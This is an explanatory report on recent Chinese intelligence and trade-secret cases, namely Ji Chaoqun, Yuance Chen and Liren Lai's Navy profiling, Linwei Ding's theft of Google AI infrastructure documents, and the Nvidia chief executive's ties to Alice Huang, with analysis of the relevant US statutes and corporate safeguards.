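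In May 2016 he enlisted in the US Army Reserve through a programme that recruited legal immigrants with vital skills and sped up their citizenship. On his security clearance form he denied any contact with a foreign government in the previous seven years, and he again failed to mention the intelligence officers when an army officer interviewed him. In 2018 he told the undercover agent posing as an MSS representative that his military identification would let him photograph aircraft carriers. He planned to look for cybersecurity work at the CIA, the FBI or NASA once he had citizenship and a clearance, so that he could get into their databases.

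Shriver's handlers had paid him to seek that kind of job, but prosecutors did not say that the MSS had told Ji to enlist. Ji also described his plans to a man he believed was Xu's colleague, and may have wanted to impress him.

In 2022 a jury convicted Ji of acting as an agent of China without notifying the Attorney General, of conspiring to do so and of lying to the army. It acquitted him on two counts of wire fraud, the Department of Justice reported. In January 2023 the judge sentenced him to eight years in prison. In November 2024 President Biden granted clemency to Ji and Xu, and they returned to China in an exchange that freed three Americans.

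### Chen, Lai and the US Navy

Chen came to the United States on a visa in 2015 and later became a permanent resident, Newsday reported. The Korea Daily calls him Qian Yuanshi, evidently a different rendering of the same name. Liren Lai, who lived in China and told US officials that he was an online retailer, recruited Chen in about 2021. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, left open whether Lai was an undercover officer or just a useful contact. The Department of Justice's *Two Men Sentenced for Acting as Agents of the People's Republic* (2026) describes Lai as an intermediary between Chen and MSS officers, which fits either possibility.

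Chen's first known job was to help pay someone else. In January 2022, while he and Lai were in China, they arranged for people in the United States to leave a backpack containing about $10,000 in a locker at a recreational facility in Livermore, California, a dead drop that avoided a meeting. According to The Daily Beast's *FBI Arrests Chinese Citizens Yuance Chen and Liren Lai Accused of Spying*, the FBI complaint alleges that Chen had his wife deliver the backpack and apparently negotiated $1,500 for himself. The $10,000 was for national security information that the MSS had already received from another person, a former US government employee according to ClearanceJobs' *DOJ Charges Two in Chinese Espionage Plot Targeting U.S. Navy Personnel* (2025). In May 2025 the MSS directed Lai to arrange another payment, of about $20,000, according to EconoTimes' *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in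 U.S. China Intelligence Case* (2026).

Between the two payments, Chen looked for possible sources in the Navy. He obtained photographs of Navy Base Kitsap in Washington state and photographs and videos of recruits and sailors inside a Navy recruiting station in southern California. He also collected identifying information about a Navy employee and kept detailed biographical notes on personnel whom the MSS might approach. Lai brought him a mobile phone for covert communication in March 2023, and Chen met MSS officers in China in 2024 and 2025.

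The men's guilty pleas do not necessarily confirm every detail in the charges. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, alleged in *Justice Department Charges Two Individuals With Acting As Agents Of The PRC* (2025) that Chen had photographs of a bulletin board at the recruiting station. The board listed recent recruits with their programmes and home towns, and most had given their home town as "China". The Korea Daily reports that Chen's wife took the pictures. According to the charges, MSS officers also told Chen what to say to recruits about payment and which Navy jobs they preferred recruits to seek. Chen had contacted the Navy employee through social media, and in 2025 the two toured the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln together. ClearanceJobs noted that nobody had accused the employee of wrongdoing, and speculated that the employee might have helped the FBI uncover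 the operation.

After their arrest in June 2025, Chen and Lai said they had not been free to refuse the MSS, according to The Korea Daily. The claim is more plausible for Lai, who lived under Chinese jurisdiction and had a legal duty to assist intelligence work. Chen lived in Oregon, apparently bargained over his fee, and discussed pay with MSS officers in China. Being paid does not rule out coercion, but both men made the claim while facing up to ten years in prison, and the Justice Department's account of the case describes no threat against either of them.

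Lai pleaded guilty on 12 December 2025 and Chen on 20 February 2026, according to IANS's *Two Chinese agents jailed in US military case* (2026). On 30 October 2026 a court sentenced each to 30 months in prison and three years of supervised release.

### The recruitment cycle and the work it produced

Most steps of conventional espionage appear in both cases, although the public record says much more about Ji's recruitment than about Chen's.

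| Step | Ji | Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting | At a recruitment fair in China | By Lai, in about 2021 |
| Assessing | Probably; the FBI thought the reports were partly a test | No public detail |
| Developing | Dinners, spy stories, meetings in Nanjing | No public detail |
| Recruiting | Yes; he agreed to take on tasks | Yes, through Lai |
| Training and handling | A task, a disguised email, money back | Tasks, instructions, a covert phone, meetings, talks about pay |
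| Handing over | From the Beijing officer to Xu | From Lai to MSS officers |

The work was modest. Ji bought reports online that were awkward to buy from Nanjing. Chen ran errands, examined a notice board and befriended someone in the Navy. In a similar case, FBI special agent Spiro Fokas's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* identified a tour operator in California as an MSS courier. For jobs like these, a service needs someone who can be in the United States without attracting attention and has an American bank card or an ordinary reason to travel. Technical skill hardly matters; Ji had a degree in electrical engineering but did not need it to buy the reports.

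Low-level work can still do harm by helping an intelligence service choose whom to approach. If it knows which engineer has relatives in Jiangsu, or which recruit is about to enter a useful Navy job, it can approach fewer people and choose them better. Neither case shows how often this succeeds. Prosecutors described people the MSS might have recruited using Ji's reports or Chen's notes, but did not describe anyone it had recruited that way.

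Nearly all the people Ji and Chen profiled seem to have been of Chinese origin. McKay wrote that Chinese services typically concentrate on ethnic Chinese, mainly because of cultural and linguistic affinity. Mattis's explanation, ease of travel to China, fits the facts equally well. The people on these lists were targets, and being listed is not evidence of disloyalty.

### Section 951

Prosecutors charged Ji, Chen and Lai under section 951 of Title 18 of the US Code, which makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. An agent is someone who agrees to operate in the country under the "direction or control" of a foreign government or official. Accredited diplomats and people engaged in a legal commercial transaction are exempt.

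The crime that headlines often call being an "unregistered agent" is formally a failure to notify the Attorney General, and the FBI checked whether Ji had given notice. Since a spy would not do so, in practice the law punishes the secret relationship with the handler. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the information was secret or that anyone stole it.

That fits recruited civilians well, because much of what they do would be legal if they did it for themselves. Anyone in the United States can buy a background report or make friends with a sailor. Prosecutors could charge Jinchao Wei, a sailor on the USS Essex, with espionage because he had access to national defence information and sold it to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000. His sentence was 200 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*, more than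 six times as long as Chen's or Lai's.

The law also applies well beyond military matters. The Department of Justice's *Political Operative Sentenced to 48 Months in Federal Prison* describes the case of Yaoning "Mike" Sun, who acted as an illegal agent of China while advising a candidate for a Californian city council. The conduct itself may be innocent, so it would be worrying if prosecutors could rely on contact with Chinese officials alone. They need proof that the defendant acted under Chinese direction. In Ji's case that proof included messages from his handlers and his own recorded words, and Chen and Lai admitted their guilt. Without a handler there is usually nothing to charge under section 951, so it is of little use against entrepreneurs acting on their own initiative or unwitting collaborators.

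### A spotter's view of an AI lab

Neither case concerned AI research, and neither shows that the MSS has compiled a similar list of AI researchers, but the method would transfer easily. A spotter interested in a frontier AI lab would want to know who works there, on which team, on what kind of visa and with which relatives in China. Researchers put their names on papers and describe their jobs on LinkedIn, so much of this is available from Nanjing without anyone's help. Commercial background reports can supply addresses and the names of relatives.

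The remaining details are in places few people consider sensitive, such as staff directories, organisation charts and immigration lawyers' files. A recruiter, office manager or contractor may be able to see them without access to model weights, so guarding the weights does not protect them. The nearest equivalent of the Navy's bulletin board is probably a welcome message that introduces new colleagues and mentions where they grew up. A lab can sensibly restrict access to immigration and family records, which employees would want kept private anyway, and give staff an easy way to report odd behaviour by a new friend without fear of becoming suspects themselves.

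The comparison with the military has other limits. Ji wanted a security clearance, so he had to answer a government question about foreign contacts, and his false answer became a separate crime. Most private employers don't ask about foreign contacts, and lying to them is not the same federal offence. The $12,000 that Wei received might tempt a young sailor, but it is very little to a senior AI researcher, who would find a well-funded laboratory or their own company more persuasive. Similar sums would be more tempting to the contractors and junior staff who can see the directory.

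## Linwei Ding and Google's AI infrastructure

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than a thousand internal documents while he looked for work, and later for investors, in China. Unlike Ji and Chen, he had access to valuable technology himself, and prosecutors offered no evidence that an intelligence officer had asked him for it. A jury still convicted him of economic espionage as well as theft. The judge then threw out the espionage counts, and both sides have appealed.

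### From Google to Zhisuan

The Wire China published the fullest account of the trial. Ding grew up in China, moved to California at 23 and worked for two chip companies before Google hired him in 2019. Part of his job was clustering, which means connecting thousands of chips to train one large AI model. He took notes habitually, including on a self-help book. When he read confidential pages on Moma, Google's internal website, he pasted text and screenshots into the Notes application on his work laptop.

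In August 2020 Ding began talking to a recruiter in China, who introduced him to several companies over the next two years. Meituan rejected him because he lacked experience developing GPUs, the graphics chips that most AI developers use. Another firm worried that his skills were too specific to Google. Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a data-security start-up, was more interested, and Ding spoke to its chairman, Yuan Ye, in May 2022. On 21 May he turned 129 of his notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He did the same in each of the next two months, bringing the total to nearly 600 documents.

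In June, Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,000 a month. In August, Yuan asked him to tell the staff about Moma and asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that they covered the documents but not what an employee knew after leaving the job. This is roughly the legal distinction, but Ding already had the documents in his own account.

Prosecutors say Ding was in China from late October 2022 until 25 March 2023, helping Rongshu raise money (Courthouse News, *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, 2025). After the release of ChatGPT that November, he and Yuan planned a platform for training large models, which they called Zhisuan, or "smart computing". In April 2023 they pitched it to the investment firms IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China and Sinovation Ventures, all of which declined. Ding left Rongshu at the end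 of the month, and his uploads stopped at about the same time.

He then applied on his own to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that trains and funds new companies. According to prosecutors, he named as his referee a Google vice-president who had never met him, answered the resulting email from a fake account and installed voice-changing software the day before the reference call. Nobody has established whether the call took place. MiraclePlus accepted him and later took a 7% stake in his company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which he incorporated in October 2023.

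That autumn Ding courted organisations tied to the Chinese state. He reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, would help invest 10 million yuan if the founder of MiraclePlus took part. He met officials of a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing, and his company agreed with a university in Sichuan to apply jointly for government research projects. At a MiraclePlus event in late November, he showed investors a slide with a plan to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and adapt it to Chinese conditions. Another slide listed a state-owned supercomputer maker and a ministry think tank as prospective customers.

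Around early December 2023, Ding applied to a talent plan run by a district of Shanghai, writing that he would help China to develop "world class compute infrastructure capability". Less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, he downloaded the Google files to his own computer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was booked to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. In March a grand jury indicted him on four counts of trade secret theft. The Justice Department announced that a second indictment, in February 2025, charged him with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage.

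### What he took and what it was worth

Published figures for the material Ding took range from 500 files to 14,000 pages, mainly because they count different things. The largest, 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, covers everything the government said he transferred. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) traces "more than 500" files to prosecutors' earlier account and "more than 1,000 unique files" to the later indictment. Both are minimums, so neither conflicts with the total. The government claimed that only 105 of the documents, totaling 2,425 pages, contained trade secrets, which is why the Justice Department wrote of "more than two thousand pages" after the verdict. Describing all 14,000 pages as stolen trade secrets overstates the government's case almost sixfold.

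Prosecutors sorted the 105 documents into seven categories and charged one count of theft and one of espionage for each category. The documents described the design of Google's Tensor Processing Units, the chips it builds for AI, and of its GPU systems. They also covered the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and the SmartNIC, a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. These technologies are used to train and run AI models, but the trade secrets did not include the weights of any model.

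An MIT computer science professor helped prosecutors argue at trial that the information was secret and extremely valuable, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Prosecutors told the jury that their experts thought the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system Google had spent more than ten years building. Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate all or part of the system from the 105 documents. Both could be right, since files that are not enough to build a supercomputer might still save its builders a year of mistakes. The theft charge did not require a working copy.

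The defence also disputed that the documents were legally secret. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), it argued that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that patents had already disclosed some of the information. The jury rejected this argument, but it is still a warning to AI companies, because careless labelling makes it harder to prosecute whoever takes a firm's documents.

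### Economic espionage and trade secret theft

Congress created both offences in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, and they share most of their elements. The law firm Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* lists the elements of section 1831 of Title 18, and JD Supra lists some of the elements of section 1832.

| Element | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Trade secret theft (section 1832) |
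|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly taking, copying, receiving or possessing the secret without permission | The same |
| Information | A trade secret: valuable because it is not generally known, and reasonably protected by its owner | The same, and connected with a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Who gains | A foreign government, a body it controls, or its agent | Anyone except the owner |
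| Kind of gain | Any benefit, including a strategic or reputational one | Economic |
| State of mind about the gain | Intends it or knows it will follow | Intends it |
| Injury to the owner | Not an element | Intends it or knows it will follow |
| Maximum for a person, per count | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and $250,000 |

Neither offence requires the thief to hand the secret to anyone. Ding argued before the trial that section 1831 required both disclosure and a foreign government's sponsorship of the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments in 2025. After the later acquittal, The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reported that prosecutors "never proved he was working for China", but section 1831 did not require this. Prosecutors had to prove that he intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would.

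Even in 2025 Chhabria doubted that element, finding it "dubious" that Ding wanted to benefit the Chinese government rather than himself. He still allowed the charges to proceed because a company memo described marketing to public universities and city governments, which suggested that Ding meant to serve state bodies directly.

### The verdict and the acquittal

After an 11-day trial and less than three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. The Justice Department announced it as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial. They also claimed prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, but Chhabria rejected that claim in June. On 29 June he upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to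 MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

The espionage counts depended on timing, because a defendant must have the required intent or knowledge when he commits the theft. The thefts prosecutors presented to the jury were the uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence of dealings with state bodies came from the following autumn. At a hearing in May, Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer the earlier intent from the later meetings, Courthouse News reported in *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

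The government responded that Ding had planned to work with state bodies from the start. Prosecutor Casey Boome said it would be "remarkable" to find that no rational juror could believe Ding already intended, months earlier, to do what he later did. The government also argued that the theft continued until December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his own computer and was openly seeking state partners. Chhabria replied that Ding had already stolen those files and had only moved them to a different medium. He added in June that prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

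On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) reported that he called it "the rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors won a conviction without enough evidence on one element. He found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the Chinese government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. By the last months of 2023, the evidence "merely suggested" an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

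His reasoning on timing is persuasive. Juries often infer intent from later conduct, but Ding's circumstances changed significantly in between. In April 2023 Ding and Yuan were asking private investors for money. Those investors refused, Ding left Rongshu, and the documented approaches to state-owned companies and officials came after that. He may have planned them all along, but the sequence fits someone who turned to the state after failing to raise private money.

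The remark about making money is easier to challenge. A supplier normally expects its customer to benefit from the purchase, and section 1831 covers knowing about a benefit as well as intending it. If Ding expected a state-owned company to use a platform built from Google's designs, he arguably knew that the company would benefit. If prosecutors had properly presented the December download as a separate crime, the case might have depended on this question instead of on dates.

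The ruling also described the conduct as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, conclude that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of intent. This makes the statute an odd deterrent, because a competent thief with a signed government contract is easier to convict than a disorganised one still looking for a customer, even if both copied the same files.

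On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the seven thefts, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Business Today reports the fine as $25,000.

The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can appeal this kind of acquittal because the appeals court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. The court will ask whether any rational jury could have convicted, reading the evidence in the government's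 favour. That standard gives the government a real chance of winning, particularly on what Ding knew.

On 19 October 2026, before the appeals were decided, the State Department imposed sanctions on Shanghai Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities, freezing any assets they have under US jurisdiction. The department said it included MiraclePlus because it gave Ding's company seed money. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) notes that this does not establish that MiraclePlus itself took anything from Google. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. The State Department had first used the law that authorizes such sanctions, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in February, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions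 Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Sanctions can reach an investor in Beijing whom no US court will ever try, but the government can impose them without proving its claims to a jury.

### Chenguang Gong's longer sentence

Chenguang Gong, the engineer mentioned in the 2026 US counter-intelligence bulletin, stole missile-detection secrets. A Los Angeles-area company hired him in January 2023 to manage the design of chips for infrared sensors. Between 30 March and 26 April he moved more than 3,600 files to three personal storage devices, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. He copied more than 1,800 of them after accepting a job with a competitor. Some of the files contained blueprints for sensors that detect nuclear missile launches from space or warn aircraft of heat-seeking missiles.

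Gong's interest in the Chinese state was much better documented than Ding's, and it came before the theft. He applied to talent plans from about 2014 until 2022. In a 2019 email he wrote that he "took a risk" by travelling to China for the programmes while working for an American military contractor.

Prosecutors nevertheless let him plead guilty to a single count of trade secret theft, with no espionage count. Judge John F. Walter sentenced him to 46 months, almost four times Ding's term, and fined him $100,000. In their sentencing memorandum, prosecutors argued that he had a long record of stealing technology to benefit China's military. They could therefore present the connection with China to the judge without proving it to a jury as an element of the crime.

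The two sentences are hard to compare because different judges imposed them, the Justice Department valued the secrets of Gong's company at hundreds of millions of dollars, and his files had direct military uses. But the cases do show that a lawyer's choice between the two statutes matters less than their names suggest. Section 1832 allows up to ten years per count, and both men received less than five.

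### A collector with nobody giving orders

Ding fits the description of a non-traditional collector well. He chose what to copy, found his own investors and cited China's national AI policies in his presentations. He wanted support from a talent plan and state-owned customers. No one has shown that any official asked him for Google's files. Chhabria's phrase about making money off the Chinese government is close to Mattis's point about market incentives.

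Section 1831 is poorly suited to that arrangement. It works best when a state officer is directly involved, as Ji's handler, Xu Yanjun, was. It also worked against Walter Liew, who sold a DuPont manufacturing process to companies owned by the Chinese state. His was the first federal jury conviction under the section. But in July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its case against the state-owned Pangang Group, one of the alleged buyers, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). An entrepreneur who steals first and looks for a state customer afterwards may lack the required intent at the time of the theft.

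Such people can still be prosecuted under section 1832, which covered everything Ding did at Google, regardless of who his future customers were. Congress could extend section 1831 to anyone whose theft advances a foreign government's published goals, but China's published goals cover most of advanced technology. Almost any engineer who stole files and then took a job in Shenzhen would count as a spy. Boome himself told the jury that it is "not a crime to want to help China succeed", and such a broad law would make that assurance hard to believe.

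### What Google missed

Google had plenty of data on Ding. One system, nicknamed Santa, recorded about 3 trillion data points a day across the company, and other software logged six million uploads and downloads. But its tool for detecting suspicious transfers relied on clues such as a document's author or original folder. A Google security employee testified that Ding's copying and pasting removed those clues.

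Google's security also failed against simpler tactics. When Ding went to China in late 2023, he left his badge with his intern and asked her to swipe it periodically to make it look as if he were in the office. His laptop's internet address showed that he was abroad, but nobody at Google compared it with the badge records. The intern testified that colleagues often swiped in for each other after the company ordered staff back to the office, which would have made badge records poor evidence of attendance anyway.

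Google had its best chance to catch Ding on 8 December. Its security staff had noticed 66 files that he had uploaded, some with information about employees, and suspected that he was leaving and might poach colleagues. An investigator called him in China, where it was 1am, and noted that the room was dark and Ding looked dishevelled. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator closed the case without finding the other thousand or so files. According to the Justice Department's dates, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer after this.

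In late December, someone outside Google told the company about Ding's presentation at MiraclePlus, which the incubator had written up publicly the day after the event. Google suspended his network access within about an hour and remotely locked his laptop when he came to the office the next morning, but he had already deleted thousands of PDFs from it. Investigators then used the logs to reconstruct what he had copied. The logs had been thorough enough to prove the theft all along, but nobody had a reason to read them closely until the tip.

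## The Nvidia chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence contact

Little is settled about Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chip company Nvidia, and Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman whom some US officials suspect of working with the MSS. This is partly because private conversations leave no record like the upload logs that let Google reconstruct what Linwei Ding took. Alice Huang's Chinese name is Huang Le, and she is not related to Jensen Huang. No court has tested the allegations about her, most of which come from unnamed officials describing secret intelligence.

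### From the first reports to the Senate hearing

Alice Huang was a senior executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer. On 29 October, Business Standard's *US intelligence links Nvidia CEO contact to China spying concerns* (2026) relayed reports that US agencies had identified a Megaspeed executive with ties to Jensen Huang as a Chinese intelligence asset. Jensen Huang called the ties with Megaspeed routine, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026). On 6 November, the New York Times reported that the MSS had recruited Alice Huang. Its evidence included a classified memo by Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, who had asked Wray about Chinese students as a senator in 2018.

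*Nvidia's CEO probe and Singapore ties* (Chee, 2026) reports that Nvidia began its own inquiry into whether foreign spies had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia's shares fell sharply and Huang resigned, although some accounts say the board ousted him. The board reinstated him on 23 November. NPR reported that the board cited input from the US government and said his return posed no national security risk. *US senators grill Nvidia CEO over affair with alleged Chinese spy* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that President Trump had urged the board to take Huang back and that the administration had given board members assurances about him.

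Those assurances rested on less high-level discussion than the board may have realised. The Reuters article *Exclusive-US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (Banco, 2026) reports that the National Security Council held no cabinet-level meeting on the matter and that Rubio took no part in Trump's conversations about it. The assurances were also about Huang, and it could be true that he was no threat to national security even if she was an asset.

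Two House committees questioned Jensen Huang under oath on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee did so in public two days later. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he denied ever giving Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information. He added that during their dealings he "did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset or a spy", though he may not be in a position to know whether that belief was correct. Newsweek's report on the hearing quoted a Justice Department official as saying the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia.

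China denies the espionage allegations and has called them smears. *Absurd questions, political witch hunt* (Liu, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, cited Chinese analysts who compared the hearing to McCarthy-era witch hunts. Neither Reuters nor Newsweek could reach Alice Huang, so her own account is missing. One source in The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026) said she was living in Beijing with the knowledge of security officials.

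### What the agencies disagree about

According to Banco, the main officials agree on the underlying facts, including that Alice Huang had contact with people associated with the MSS, but disagree about what the contact means. Rubio's memo indicated that the MSS had recruited her, potentially as an asset. The FBI, which is responsible for counter-intelligence investigations, has told officials that the intelligence does not show that she is an officer or an asset. The CIA thinks the reporting does not clearly show that she held sensitive national security information or passed it to China, but it has left open the possibility of new evidence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said her status was unclear.

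The CIA's analysis also offers a less sinister, possibly innocent, explanation for the contact: Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services. A later briefing for congressional staff is consistent with this. CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO* reports that US officials told the staff that the MSS may have been watching Alice Huang, and that it sought information from her after her relationship with Jensen Huang began. On that account, the ministry tried to use a relationship that already existed.

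In early December the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that any Chinese national is subject to laws requiring them to share information with Chinese intelligence. The New York Times took this as broad confirmation of her ties to the services. Clarke (2026), a specialist in Chinese law, rightly objected in *No, New York Times* that the remark isn't specific to her, because by the same reasoning every Chinese citizen has such ties. Like Daum, he thinks that citizens can hardly refuse the security services, so it is quite plausible that she felt unable to ignore a call from the ministry, but that doesn't show what she said when she answered it.

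*Megaspeed Had Multiple Contacts with China's Spy Agency* (Political Wire, 2026) relays a Times report of 8 December that several Megaspeed executives had kept in contact with the MSS. This makes the company look more important to the ministry. It arguably weakens the idea that the ministry chose Alice Huang for her access to Nvidia's chief executive, since colleagues without that access had contacts too.

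The word "asset" has made the argument harder to follow because it can mean either a paid agent who takes instructions or just a person whom officers find useful. In *What Kind of 'Asset' Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?*, published in Newsweek in November, Tatlow wrote that US intelligence officials had concluded Alice Huang was an asset and that the MSS seemed to have pulled off "a massive intelligence coup". Tatlow and Feng (2026) were much more careful in the magazine's newsletter, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang scandal*, where they called her status unclear and said they were keeping an open mind. That is the better reading of the public evidence.

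What she was affects what investigators would have to prove, what prosecutors could charge and what could have prevented any harm.

| If Alice Huang was | Evidence that would show it | Charge that might fit | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent whom the MSS directed to cultivate him | Instructions or payment from before the relationship | Section 951, if she acted in the United States | An early warning to him |
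| A civilian whom officers pressed for information afterwards | Their requests and her replies | Section 951 only if she agreed to act under their direction there | Disclosure of the relationship, and a warning once officers showed interest |
| An executive with official contacts and nothing more | Contacts with no request about Nvidia | None for the contacts | Nothing against spying, though checks on chip sales would still matter |

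Section 951, the foreign-agent law that prosecutors used against Ji and Chen, covers only conduct in the United States. Published accounts place Alice Huang mainly in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, so the law might not apply to her even if she took orders. US prosecutors do not appear to have charged her. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Links Deepen Scrutiny of Alice Huang* (2026). A chip-smuggling charge would not require any tie to the MSS.

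### Secrets, chips and policy

The evidence differs greatly for three possible harms that commentary on the case tends to conflate: that Alice Huang learned secrets, that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and that China gained influence over US policy.

Nvidia's chief executive knows about unreleased products, what customers are buying, and probably a fair amount about officials' views on export rules. Nobody has publicly identified any such information that Alice Huang learned. Nvidia says that no secrets were compromised. The CIA's assessment, as Reuters describes it, is consistent with that, but it concerns national security information, which may not include a company's commercial plans. Jensen Huang's House testimony did not settle whether she learned anything sensitive. *What Jensen Huang Told Congress Behind Closed Doors* (Bower, 2026) notes that, by the committee chairmen's count,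 he said "I do not recall" 138 times. The count is hard to interpret without the questions, but it is nearly impossible to investigate a conversation that he has forgotten and nobody recorded.

The diversion of chips has the most evidence behind it. The Information reported that Megaspeed helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments to Chinese businesses, according to China Money Network. The New York Times separately reported at least $4.8 billion in equipment purchases by a Megaspeed affiliate. These figures do not confirm each other, because buying equipment is legal and sending restricted chips to China is not. CNBC traced a former investment of Alice Huang's to a Chinese data centre whose main customer was Huawei's cloud business, but did not establish that the centre used Nvidia chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

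Singapore has investigated Megaspeed over suspected false declarations, and treats that investigation as separate from any question of espionage. The authorities held Alice Huang's passport from June 2025 until February 2026, then let her leave with a stern warning and barred her from returning. Singapore says that in July 2025 it asked the FBI and the Justice Department to help it get information from Supermicro, the American company that supplied Megaspeed with servers, and that repeated requests produced little.

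Jensen Huang told senators that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. He conceded that some Nvidia chips reach China inside computers, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling, he replied, "Not that I recall." Investigators can examine a company without interviewing its chief executive, but if they have not looked hard, the official's statement that the department has no evidence of wrongdoing is less reassuring. Banco reports that many US officials consider Megaspeed's alleged diversion of chips a greater threat than the relationship, and they are probably right, given what is public.

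The claim about policy rests mostly on coincidence. The Trump administration relaxed controls on chip exports to China over the past year, and Jensen Huang had pressed it to. He had access to Trump and Republican senators, and met them on the same day while technology companies were seeking permission to sell some top chips to China (TBS News, *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*). In June 2026 Warren complained that he had found time for a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and a trip to meet President Xi, but not for a public hearing (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*, 2026).

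Nvidia stood to earn a great deal from Chinese sales, and its chief executive argued for them openly, so his advocacy can be explained without a spy's influence. Showing that Alice Huang influenced him would require evidence that he changed his position, or learned a new argument, because of her, and no such evidence is public.

### Which safeguards reach a chief executive

The controls that AI companies rely on would have done little here. Software that monitors for unusual downloads does not detect conversations over dinner, and security staff seldom investigate their own chief executive. Executives of private AI companies do not hold a security clearance by default, so most of them never have to answer the government's questions about foreign contacts.

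Jensen Huang had a security clearance, and people who hold one generally have to report close relationships with foreign nationals. That duty is not much use if they don't know its terms. Huang told the House committees that he had no idea what type of clearance he had and that he knew nothing of the MSS, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

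The obvious step was to give Jensen Huang a defensive briefing, a warning that a foreign service may be targeting him. He says he never received one about Alice Huang. There seems to have been time for it. The New York Times reported that Taiwan began monitoring her in 2024 after guidance from the US government, and the FBI heard about Singapore's investigation in July 2025. By his account, the relationship began in late 2024 and lasted until late 2025 or early 2026. Officials may have been interested only in chips at first, or have feared that a briefing would expose their sources or alert people they were investigating. Those are real reasons to wait, but a briefing would do very little harm compared with losing a chief executive in a public scandal. Trump reportedly learned of the suspicions and chose to do nothing, according to Shanklin (2026), in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang may have been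 the target*.

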